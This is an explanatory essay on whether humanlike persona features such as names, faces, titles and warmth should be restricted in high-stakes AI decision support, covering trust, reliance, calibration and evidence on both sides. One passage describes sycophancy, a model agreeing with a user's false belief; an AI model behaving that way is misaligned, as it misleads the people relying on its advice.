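# Should humanlike persona features be restricted in high-stakes AI decision support?

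## Humanlike features, deference and calibration

Decision support software advises a person who still makes the decision. A hospital program suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts or rejects it. A legal program flags a defect in an eviction notice, and the tenant decides whether to contest it. Older systems mostly showed a score, an alert or a ranked list. Systems that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in fluent conversation, and their designers can also give them a persona, such as a nurse named Anna with a kind face and a calm voice. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether designers should be free to do this when the decision concerns a person's health, liberty or life. Much of the disagreement is about how such features affect people's judgement, and the terms for describing those effects are easy to confuse.

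### Persona features and anthropomorphism

Persona features are designed cues that make a system seem like a person. Six of them matter for advice:

- a name, such as "Anna" in place of "Symptom Checker";
- a face, which may be a photograph, a drawing or an animated figure;
- a voice, with its accent, pace and intonation;
- first-person speech ("I think", "I'd suggest");
- a professional title, such as "Dr." or "attorney";
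- a warm manner, or warmth: empathy, validation, informal speech and whatever else signals friendliness and good intent.

Suppose a woman types that her left calf has swollen since a long flight. A plain system could reply:

> Recommendation: ultrasound scan of the left leg today. Reason: swelling in one calf after a long flight can indicate a blood clot in a deep vein.

A humanlike one could reply, beside a photograph of a smiling woman in a white coat:

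> Hi Maria, I'm Dr. Anna. I'm so sorry. That sounds worrying. I've thought about what you told me, and I'd like you to have an ultrasound scan of your left leg today. Swelling in one calf after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in a deep vein. You were right to ask me about it.

The medical content is identical. The additions have no bearing on whether Maria has a clot or how often the system is right about clots, but she could easily take some of them as evidence. For example, a title implies exams and a licence that someone could revoke, and "I've thought about" implies a deliberate check. To isolate the effect of the persona, a researcher has to keep the recommendation fixed in this way, and vary the cues one at a time to learn which one matters.

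Plainness is a matter of degree, because all language is human. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the humanlike wording in 395 examples of system output, gathered from 50 sources, into 19 kinds, including expressions of intelligence, emotion, intention and vulnerability. The taxonomy also covers first-person pronouns, self-reference by name and hedging. A hedge like "not quite sure" suggests a mind aware of its limits, but it may also warn the user that the answer could be wrong. A designer who removed every humanlike expression would lose that warning too, unless something like a printed probability replaced it.

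Persona features are part of a system's design, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attribution from the design that invites it. Either can occur without the other. A patient may treat Dr. Anna's photograph as a logo, or thank a program that has no name or face. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, read understanding and empathy into its replies, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. A design rule can therefore remove a persona feature without removing much of the attribution.

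*On seeing human* (2007) proposes three reasons why people respond to machines this way: knowledge about people comes to mind most readily when they interpret anything else, they want to explain and understand the behaviour of whatever they are dealing with, and they want company. All three would seem to apply to a frightened patient who is alone at night with a program whose workings she cannot see.

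Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, offered a different account. They reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", including gender stereotypes and politeness. In the politeness experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave the rating on that same computer than when they gave it on a different one. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism cannot explain such results, because people respond socially without believing that the machine is a person. If they are right, a user who knows that Dr. Anna is software may still respond to her title and tone, and a label reading "this is an AI" would not necessarily prevent it.

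### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is what a person believes or feels about an adviser's dependability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Deference is the behaviour of forming or changing a decision to match the advice. Most researchers call this reliance.

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as an action. Attitudes lead to intentions and intentions to actions, but other factors intervene at each step. An operator may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it would take more effort than it saves. Behavior can also be the opposite of what an attitude would suggest. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored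 high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the rest detected 18.7%.

So a study showing that a friendly face raises trust ratings does not show that it changes anyone's decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and similarly concludes that users can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them, and that a trust questionnaire does not measure whether they followed the system's advice at the right times.

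Whether deference is harmful depends on the advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also treat overreliance as behavior rather than a feeling, and note that it is typically unintentional. Both errors predate AI. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

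Two mechanisms often appear in explanations of overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Sycophancy is a fault in the model, which tends to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. Sycophancy is harder to detect by counting changed answers, because users have no reason to change a wrong answer that the model has endorsed.

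Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on an adviser and how reliable the adviser is. Lee and See defined it for trust, where a mismatch is either overtrust or distrust, but the idea also applies to behaviour. Calibration is a coarse measure because it concerns only the overall level of reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten decisions and an adviser that is right in seven. A person who follows seven of the ten recommendations looks perfectly calibrated, but she gets all ten decisions right if the three she rejects are wrong, and only four right if those three are correct.

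Those outcomes differ in discrimination, the rate at which a person follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. In the first case it is 100 percentage points. In the second, she follows four of the seven right recommendations and all three wrong ones, so it is about minus 43. Lee and See described two related properties of trust. Resolution is whether trust tracks differences in capability finely enough, and specificity is whether it does so for each function and at each moment.

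They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They singled out synthetic conversational partners for careful evaluation because people might attribute human characteristics to the machine and form false expectations of it. But they also suggested that designers might use degrees of synthetic speech to calibrate trust, much as a degraded image makes viewers less sure of what it shows.

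### How researchers measure deference

To see whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual experiment, a participant reads a case and answers, sees the advice, then answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of this kind. To test a persona, the researcher randomly assigns participants to a plain or humanlike adviser and gives both groups the same recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after the advice. Comparing the switches with the true answers shows which were useful and which were harmful.

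Agreement with an AI is evidence of deference only when the AI's advice differs from the person's first answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own answer. If Maria's doctor suspected a clot before opening the program, her agreeing with it afterwards doesn't show that she deferred to it. Some researchers follow an older convention and count a person as overrelying if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer as advice and keep it, even though the advice changed nothing. Two papers can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

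Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in this design may anchor on their own first answer, and that many real decisions include no independent first answer. Maria, for example, would be unlikely to write down a diagnosis before opening the chat. If anchoring makes participants less willing to change their answers, the experiment will understate how much an adviser sways undecided people. The alternative is to show the advice from the start and compare groups. This is closer to ordinary use, but researchers can't see whether any one person changed their mind. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

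### A worked example

Suppose an adviser and a user each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. They give the same answer in 60 cases, so the advice changes nothing there. They disagree in the other 40, and because only two answers are possible, exactly one of them is right each time. Suppose the adviser is right in 25 of these and the user in 15.

The user switches to the adviser's answer in 60% of the cases where the adviser is right, gaining 15 correct answers, and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong, losing 6. The advice therefore gives her a net gain of 9 correct answers.

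If the adviser's persona makes her 10 percentage points more likely to switch, whether the advice is good or bad, she gains 17.5 cases (70% of 25) and loses 7.5 (50% of 15), for a net gain of 10. The half cases are averages over many such sets of cases. Overreliance rises, but accuracy also rises because underreliance falls by more.

The same persona makes the user's results worse when the adviser is weaker. If the adviser is right in only 15 of the 40, the user gains 9 and loses 10 without the persona, a net loss of 1. With the persona, she gains 10.5 and loses 12.5, a net loss of 2.

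| In the 40 disagreements | Adviser right in 25, plain | Adviser right in 25, persona | Adviser right in 15, plain | Adviser right in 15, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 15 | 17.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Follows wrong advice (overreliance) | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 9 | 7.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Net change in correct answers | +9 | +10 | −1 | −2 |
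| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

Discrimination stays at 20 points throughout, so the persona has changed how readily the user switches but not how well she can tell good advice from bad.

More generally, if a persona adds the same amount *d* to both switching rates, the number of correct answers changes by *d* × (*R* − *W*), where *R* is the number of disagreements in which the adviser is right and *W* is the number in which it is wrong. In yes-or-no cases, *R* exceeds *W* exactly when the adviser is more accurate overall than the unaided user, because they score the same on cases where they agree. So the same persona on the same system could help a patient who knows little and harm a specialist who knows more than the system.

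The persona can also improve or worsen calibration. In the first pair of columns, the adviser is right in 62.5% of the disagreements. The user follows it in 52.5% of them when it is plain and in 62.5% when it has the persona, which exactly matches the adviser's accuracy. In the second pair, the adviser is right in only 37.5% of the disagreements, and the persona raises the share in which the user follows it from 47.5% to 57.5%, further above the adviser's accuracy.

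An exact match still leaves many errors. Guo and colleagues' method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into a part due to following the AI too often or too seldom and a part due to following it in the wrong cases. If the X-rays hold enough information for perfect judgment, the ideal decision-maker would gain all 25 answers from the better adviser and lose none. The user of the plain version gains 9, which is 16 short. She switches 21 times, and 21 well-chosen switches would gain 21 answers, so 4 of the missing answers come from switching too seldom and 12 from switching in the wrong cases. With the persona she switches 25 times, which is the right number, so all 15 missing answers come from switching in the wrong cases.

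Something similar can happen with features unrelated to personas. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice.

The arithmetic so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine or war. Suppose each wrong switch does twice as much harm as each right switch does good. The better adviser's balance is then 15 − 12 = 3 without the persona and 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 with it, so the persona leaves people worse off even though it raises accuracy.

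A shift in deference therefore does not by itself show that calibration has become worse, or that anyone has come to harm. The dispute over restriction turns on three questions:

1. Do persona features shift deference at all, as opposed to trust ratings? This needs experiments that record decisions and vary the features while the advice stays the same.
2. Is the shift harmful? That depends on how often the adviser is right when it differs from the user, on what each kind of error costs, and on whether the persona really does raise both switching rates equally. One that raised overreliance more would reduce discrimination, and the case against it would be much stronger.
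3. Would removing the features repair the harm? If removal only lowers both rates by the same amount, it runs the sums above in reverse, protecting the users of weak advisers at the expense of those whose adviser is better than they are.

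## The case for restricting humanlike features

Several computer scientists, philosophers and ethicists think that designers should leave persona features out of systems that give serious advice, or at least have to justify including them. They start from different worries, but most of what they say about advice fits into one argument:

1. Persona features suggest competence, care or accountability that the system may not have.
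2. People respond to those suggestions even when they know that the adviser is software.
3. When someone's health, liberty or life depends on the decision, the resulting errors can be grave.
4. The features carry no information about whether a particular piece of advice is right.
5. Designers should therefore leave them out unless they have a good reason to include them.

### How well the steps hold

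Names, avatars and conversational language can lead people to credit a system with more agency, benevolence and competence than it has, according to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026). Freire and colleagues cite an analysis by Maeda and Stark of the impressions that chatbots create: that the system knows the user, is sure of itself and cares, and that someone at the company is watching over the conversation. The last impression, which concerns accountability, could matter a great deal to Maria, the patient with the swollen calf. If she thinks a clinician reviews what Dr. Anna tells her, she has less reason to call one herself.

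Such impressions would do little harm if the cues behind them were reliable. A human doctor's title is somewhat reliable, but a designer can add "Dr." to the name of any program, good or bad, in a few seconds.

The second step draws on work such as Nass and Moon's politeness experiments. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect with fluent text. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds, and people who see them still know they are looking at clouds.

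The third step explains why advice about a blood clot might need stricter rules than a film recommendation. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* suggests that in low-stakes settings humanlike cues may mainly affect how likeable a system seems, but in healthcare and finance they may bias people's judgement of how risky its advice is.

The fourth step is clearly true of a name, a photograph or a title. Dr. Anna's photograph would show the same smiling woman in a white coat even if the system wrongly told Maria to ignore the swelling. The step is less certain for wording and voice, because a hedge or a hesitant tone could vary with the system's uncertainty. But a designer would have to build that link deliberately, and the hedge would then have the kind of justification that the fifth step requires.

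The conclusion does not follow from the first four steps alone. As the worked example showed, a persona that carries no information can still raise accuracy by making people less likely to reject good advice. To argue that an uninformative persona should be left out, supporters of restriction also need a view about who bears the burden of proof. Freire and colleagues put it on the designer, who they say should avoid humanlike cues "whose social and epistemic implications exceed what is required" for the system to work in its intended context.

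One reason to place the burden there is that companies gain from the features whether or not users do. In *Robert*, Hindi (2025) quotes Lionel Robert, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, calling users' dependence on chatbots "problematic" but "good for business". Philosophy News' *The Precautionary Approach to AI* predicts that the most powerful technology companies will take humanlike design as far as it can go. Companies also know much more than their users about a system's limits and commercial aims, so they are better able to justify the features, if a justification exists.

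### A doctor who looks like an alien

The most detailed proposal for medicine comes from Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025). In *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, they argue that medical AI should be "xenomorphic", meaning that it should look as unlike a human doctor as possible. They suggest giving it a physical or virtual body with, for example, an abnormally large head, four arms, three eyes, no nose and scaly skin, and fluent speech in a distinctly non-human voice.

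Part of their case rests on the uncanny valley, a pattern that Masahiro Mori described in 1970. People warm to robots as the likeness to humans increases, but many feel revulsion when it is almost complete. Milford and colleagues think mismatches are especially off-putting, as when a lifelike face speaks with a synthetic voice. The uncanny valley gives little support to the argument about deference. If a nearly human Dr. Anna repels Maria, Maria is less likely to follow her advice, and the company has its own motive to redesign her. Philosophy News even suggests that the uncanny valley may be one of the only deterrents to humanlike design. Milford and colleagues acknowledge that the revulsion may fade as such faces become common, and a title in a text chat seems unlikely to provoke it.

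Milford and colleagues make a stronger point about bias. To show where the search for a trustworthy appearance could lead, they combined findings about human faces, clothing and rank into a ChatGPT prompt for an attractive, well-dressed, intensely smiling Asian woman with brown eyes and a high brow ridge, named "Prof. Dr Medical AI". A company that designed AI doctors this way would spread dominant cultures' views about who deserves trust. Matching the face to each patient's age, gender and ethnicity could seem manipulative if the patient had not agreed to it. Letting patients choose would respect their autonomy, but the paper questions how many would follow the advice of a doctor they had dressed as a clown, so it might not improve their health.

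This objection holds whatever the effect on deference. It also applies to names and voices, which, like faces, suggest a gender and often an ethnicity. But removing the face would address it just as well as adding two arms.

Milford and colleagues' deepest objection is that nobody can extract a set of features from the relationship between doctor and patient and install them in a machine. They accept that good relationships improve health, but they don't think this is a reason to make medical AI more humanlike. Following the physicians Pellegrino and Mount, they see healing as the restoration of a person's sense of wholeness. In their view, a doctor can take part in it because the doctor is also a human being who has known illness and loss. An AI that imitates a doctor could not, and might weaken patients' relationships with real doctors. An AI designed to seem alien would compete with doctors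 less directly, and patients might form a different sort of bond with it, as they do with therapy dogs.

It is unclear whether appearance makes the difference here. Milford and colleagues say that people already use ChatGPT in place of a doctor, though it has neither a human face nor a medical title. They concede that doing so may be worthwhile where patients cannot easily see a doctor. They support the proposal with a philosophical argument but no experiment, and they admit that patients might find the alien monstrous and would still attribute a humanlike mind to it.

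Milford and colleagues' proposal also does not fit easily with the rest of the case for restriction. They want patients to form intimate, comforting relationships with the alien, so their design could drop the human looks but keep the warm manner. That would not reassure someone who worries that warmth makes people too ready to agree.

### Machines that say "I"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and the author of a standard textbook on interface design, has a more modest target, which is how AI systems are pictured and how they phrase their replies. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismissed pictures of humanoid robots pretending to think as archaic and misguided. He later debated Michael Muller, a researcher who builds conversational tools, in *On AI Anthropomorphism*. There he criticized a refusal from ChatGPT: "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request."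 He would replace it with a statement that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Machines, he wrote, "are not an 'I' and shouldn't pretend to be human". He has not softened his view since. FlowingData quotes a New York Times report in which he calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea".

Shneiderman is mainly concerned that a tool that apologizes as "I" hides the legal responsibility of the people and organizations that design it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly criticizes legislation that describes tools as "making" consequential decisions. In medicine, the worry is that a patient who receives bad advice will blame "Dr. Anna", a persona nobody can sue or strike off the medical register, instead of the company or the hospital.

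He also thinks that making computers imitate people produces poor tools. Designers who assume that a computer should talk may neglect what it does better than a person, such as displaying a large amount of information at once. Maria's doctor might learn more from a chart of the possible diagnoses and their probabilities than from a conversation with a humanlike AI.

Muller replied that an interface can have a social presence without a mind, and that "I" is a style of interaction that seems to work for people. He had helped build a programming assistant with a persona, and reported that its users saw it as nothing more than a "smart toaster". That is some evidence that a persona need not confuse anyone, but programmers' reactions are a poor guide to how a frightened patient would respond. Muller also said he would support strict regulation of AI systems that feign humanness to fool people,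 so the two disagree more about whether an interface should say "I" than about deception.

Shneiderman's rewritten refusal removes the "I" and names the company. Naming the company probably does more for accountability, and a designer could do that while keeping the "I": "I'm a program that OpenAI designed, and it doesn't allow me to answer this."

### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that AI allows anybody to make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his demand that governments make it a crime to create them or pass them on. His reasons were mainly political. A hostile essay, Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), quotes the central one, that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which people cannot give if they are misinformed.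 The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues similarly in *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024) that conversational AI posing as a person is a profound danger to democracies.

A counterfeit has to pass for the real thing. Dr. Anna would be a counterfeit if the company let Maria believe a human doctor was typing, but it is much less clear that she would be one if "AI system" were printed under her photograph. Dennett's argument therefore more directly supports a rule requiring AI systems to be disclosed than a rule against giving them human names and faces.

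Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* has no such limit. It argues that robots should look and sound like robots, because there is no benefit in letting AI appear human and because companies will exploit the confusion to demand "AI rights" and entrench their own power. The first reason is a bold empirical claim. If a humanlike adviser got even a few more patients to accept a scan they needed, that would be a benefit, and the benefits of a ban would have to outweigh it. The second reason has a counterpart in decision support that doesn't involve AI rights. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

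### Deception and calibration

Only some of these arguments depend on how persona features affect people's decisions. The argument from calibration does, since it holds that these features lead people to follow advice they should reject, or at least to follow advice for bad reasons and with bad results. This is an empirical claim, and not all experiments support it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between a humanlike and a machine-like voice in how much advice changed people's self-diagnoses. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design did not raise trust everywhere.

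The argument from deception and autonomy could hold even if no study found that humanlike features change decisions. Suppose Maria would have gone for the scan whichever version she used. A critic can still say that the company wronged her by leading her to believe that something cared about her. Freire and colleagues set out a version by the philosopher Marchegiani, which holds that conversational AI is likely to give users false beliefs about its humanlike attributes and that such beliefs undermine autonomy. They do so because users apply the norms of human relationships where those norms don't belong, and so act in ways that don't reflect their real intentions. Maria might not ask how often Dr. Anna is wrong, because the question seems rude. Or she might confide something about her marriage that she would never have typed into a company's database, even though the company stores it in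 one.

This argument still needs some evidence, because its first premise, which Marchegiani labels as empirical, is about what users believe. That premise is also hard to reconcile with the work of Nass and Moon, who held that people treat computers socially *without* believing that they are human. If that is the full explanation, Maria has no false belief and Marchegiani's argument doesn't apply to her. A supporter of restriction could instead say that it is wrong to influence people in a way that bypasses their judgement, whatever they believe. But they would then have to explain why a friendly voice is worse than an elegant logo or a soothing colour scheme, which nobody proposes to ban.

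### Do users already know?

One objection is that adults who open a symptom checker know they are dealing with a machine, so a persona's photograph probably doesn't deceive them.

Maria can know that she is talking to a machine and still believe that a clinician checks its replies or that "Dr." reflects official approval. Disclosure rules, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that providers make people aware they are interacting with AI, do not correct either belief.

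Users who read on the first screen that a chatbot is an AI may also not have this in mind ten minutes later, when they are deep in a sympathetic conversation and it matters. Freire and colleagues take one remedy from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, which is for the chatbot to break character periodically and remind the user what it is. Birch also suggests repeatedly prompting users to adjust the chatbot's personality, so that they notice that someone constructed it. The forum post *Human-looking robots are a bad idea* sets a stricter standard for robots, which is that their nature should be obvious without anyone having to ask or look for a mark on the neck.

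These replies show that knowing might not protect people, but not that removing humanlike features would protect them better. People would presumably still respond this way to some extent in the plainest chat window, as they did with ELIZA.

### How much to restrict

The proposals differ greatly in strength. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes the most sweeping one, calling for AI development to move away from chatbots. It argues that the chat format itself is the problem, because single authoritative answers, opaque reasoning and ease of use create an illusion of authority that erodes users' judgement. On that view, Dr. Anna's name and photograph matter much less than the format.

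A general ban on lifelike AI, like the one proposed in Current Affairs, would remove the face and the voice. Crooked Timber's *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* (2023) proposes a narrower rule, under which language models should never refer to themselves as "I", or to themselves and humans together as "we". A regulator could easily check compliance by searching for the words, but the rule would leave Maria with the photograph, the white coat and most of the sympathy.

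A plain default is weaker than a ban, because designers or users can depart from it. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) argues for this kind of plainness in voices. An academic writing in The Conversation's *We need to stop pretending AI is intelligent* already tells his own chatbots to call themselves "AI", speak in the third person, avoid emotional terms and use a flat tone. Few patients are likely to do the same, so it matters who sets the default. A default also fits the fifth step of the argument best, since it leaves room for justified exceptions. A blind patient needs a voice, for example, but not necessarily one that expresses sympathy. It is hard to decide who should judge the justifications, and by what standard.

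The narrowest option is to forbid only professional titles, white coats and other signs of a licence. The argument from deception is clearest here, because "Dr." is a specific claim that anyone can check, and for Anna it is false. There is also weak evidence for targeting signs of competence. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feeling to it were slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, so it cannot show that removing a title would affect whether people take advice. A ban on titles would also still allow designers to make Anna charming.

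## The cases for keeping the features and for regulating results instead

Some designers and health researchers would keep persona features wherever they help people describe their symptoms, understand advice or accept a correct recommendation. A separate position is that regulators should measure how often users follow an AI system's wrong advice, set a standard, and let the company's designers decide how to meet it, instead of regulating features such as a face.

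The argument from usefulness starts with the harm plain systems may do. An adviser can't consider a symptom Maria is too embarrassed to mention, and a correct recommendation does her no good if she ignores it because it came from a machine. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* cites an estimate that around 22% of US adults use AI chatbots for health care at least occasionally, so a small change in how many of them accept good advice could matter a great deal.

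### Disclosing symptoms

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues suggest in *It's Only a Computer* that virtual humans (animated characters that hold conversations) designed to be supportive and "safe" could encourage patients to disclose more. Soldiers are a natural group to test, because many hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress for fear of stigma and damage to their careers.

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of asking 24 members of the Colorado National Guard about three core symptoms after a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, which goes into their military records, and 0.33 on an anonymous version. They reported 0.79 to a virtual human that nodded, sympathized and asked follow-up questions.

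The virtual human's questions had been worded differently from those on the forms, so the researchers ran a second study with identical questions. The 126 serving and former members of the armed forces reported on average 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the virtual human and 0.17 on the form. These may be the people ordinary questionnaires miss.

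It is hard to attribute this to the persona, though. Everyone filled in the anonymous form first, so the interview gave them a second chance to remember. The form also required yes-or-no answers, while the virtual human let people talk. Neither study included a plain, faceless chatbot that asked the same open questions.

The benefit may even come from the adviser being a machine. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people disclosed more to a virtual human when the researchers told them it was autonomous than when they said a person in another room was operating it. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) gives the researchers' explanation that a computer won't look down on anyone. If they are right, a persona convincing enough to make Maria forget she is talking to software could make her more guarded.

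Survey experiments also offer little support for keeping the face. Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2015), in *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, describe a study by Lind and colleagues that asked about alcohol, drugs and sex. People disclosed more to an automated interviewer than to a human one only when they heard a voice and saw no face. A voice may have drawbacks too. *Ok Google* reports a trend towards more socially desirable answers when a voice assistant, rather than an online questionnaire, asked the questions.

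More disclosure also carries a privacy risk. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), empathetic and validating language leads users to treat a chatbot as a confidant or medical expert and reveal sensitive histories. Some of what they reveal may stay in ChatGPT's memory after the conversation ends.

### Understanding advice and acting on it

Conrad and colleagues' own experiment varied a virtual interviewer's ability to explain terms separately from how much its face moved. They asked 73 people questions from US government surveys, such as how many bedrooms a house has, about fictional households for which the researchers knew the right answers. The interviewer could clarify terms for some people, with a hidden experimenter controlling what it said, but not for others.

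People answered more accurately when the interviewer could clarify its questions. They smiled and nodded more at the livelier face, but it had no effect on accuracy. For those who favour restriction, this is the main reply to the argument that humanlike features are useful, because such features can engage people without making their answers more accurate. A plain chatbot could still explain what a deep vein is without expressing sympathy.

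Conversation may help people who find medical websites hard to use. Bickmore, Utami and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents*, argue that ordinary search engines may be unusable for people with low health literacy. They randomly assigned 89 people to look for clinical trials with either a conversational interface or the usual keyword search. Because the study compared two whole interfaces, it can't show whether a character contributes anything beyond the conversation. *A Smart Mobile App to Simplify Medical Documents and Improve Health Literacy* describes an app that improves understanding without conversation, by adding explanations to medical documents. It helped users with low health literacy most. Poor sight is likewise a reason to add a voice but no other persona feature.

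The evidence on whether people do better after using a humanlike system is mixed. *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human* cites a review of preliminary studies which suggests that online health programmes with virtual humans can work better than those without them, though the effects are small. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, Six, Schlesener and colleagues (2025) gave 209 students a two-week programme of cognitive behavioural therapy, varying whether the app's virtual agent conversed and whether it was animated. Average depression scores fell from 6.35 to 5.5, but neither feature made a significant difference. Animation raised ratings of the app's ease of use and usefulness, so a satisfaction survey alone could suggest a benefit that the depression scores didn't show.

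### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A stronger argument for persona features is that people may reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey examined this in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Some had first watched the model make forecasts and seen how far off they were.

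People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even though it beat the humans in every study. The humans' average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Of the people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one.

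Suppose the adviser once sent Maria for a scan that found nothing. She may ignore its next warning if it is a plain program, but forgive the false alarm, as she would a doctor's, if it is Dr. Anna. A persona could therefore reduce underreliance where the adviser is better than the user. This is a prediction from Dietvorst and colleagues' results, but their studies did not test it because the model had no persona.

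People do not always start out averse to algorithms, however. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. They told some people that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. They then calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

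> weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People guessed a man's weight, saw advice of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Their weight on advice is how far they moved towards the advice, as a share of the gap between it and their first guess. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 152 covered 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so people who moved further towards the advice generally did better. People also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast which songs would be popular and how attractive one person would find another.

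Algorithm appreciation weakens the argument that humanlike features are useful. If advice influences people more when it comes from a plain algorithm than from a person, a humanlike persona may be unnecessary, or may even make people less willing to follow good advice. In an earlier article, *Do People Trust Algorithms More Than Companies Realize?*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2018) wrote that companies assume their customers are wary of algorithms and "go to great lengths to hide or humanize them".

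The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Aversion appeared among those who had seen it make mistakes. People's choices also depend on whose estimate the algorithm's is compared with. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

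People may respond to advice differently in medicine than when guessing weights. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. However, people may reasonably expect a doctor to know more, so this doesn't show that they would want a computer to resemble a doctor.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts, which could be a reason to give a persona to systems that advise doctors and military analysts. But when Logg and colleagues tested 70 US national security professionals, the professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, so making the algorithm seem human might not have helped. With the algorithm's advice, they made less accurate forecasts than lay people did.

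All these experiments compare sources that people believe to be human with sources they believe to be algorithms. Anna is an algorithm with a human manner, and people might not treat her like either. Some more direct evidence comes from customer service. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites research in which humanlike cues made consumers more likely to comply with a chatbot's requests. Whether that would help or hurt depends on whether the request is sensible.

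Aversion to algorithms can also be reduced without a persona. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A doctor might accept a risk score more readily if she could adjust it by a few points. *In Praise of Computation* reports that many people, though not all, become more willing to choose an algorithm over a human when they learn something about it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites evidence that transparency and "perceived smartness" both increase the adoption of AI in online medical consultations, but a false medical title might also make an AI seem smarter.

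### Matching the cues to the system, the task and the user

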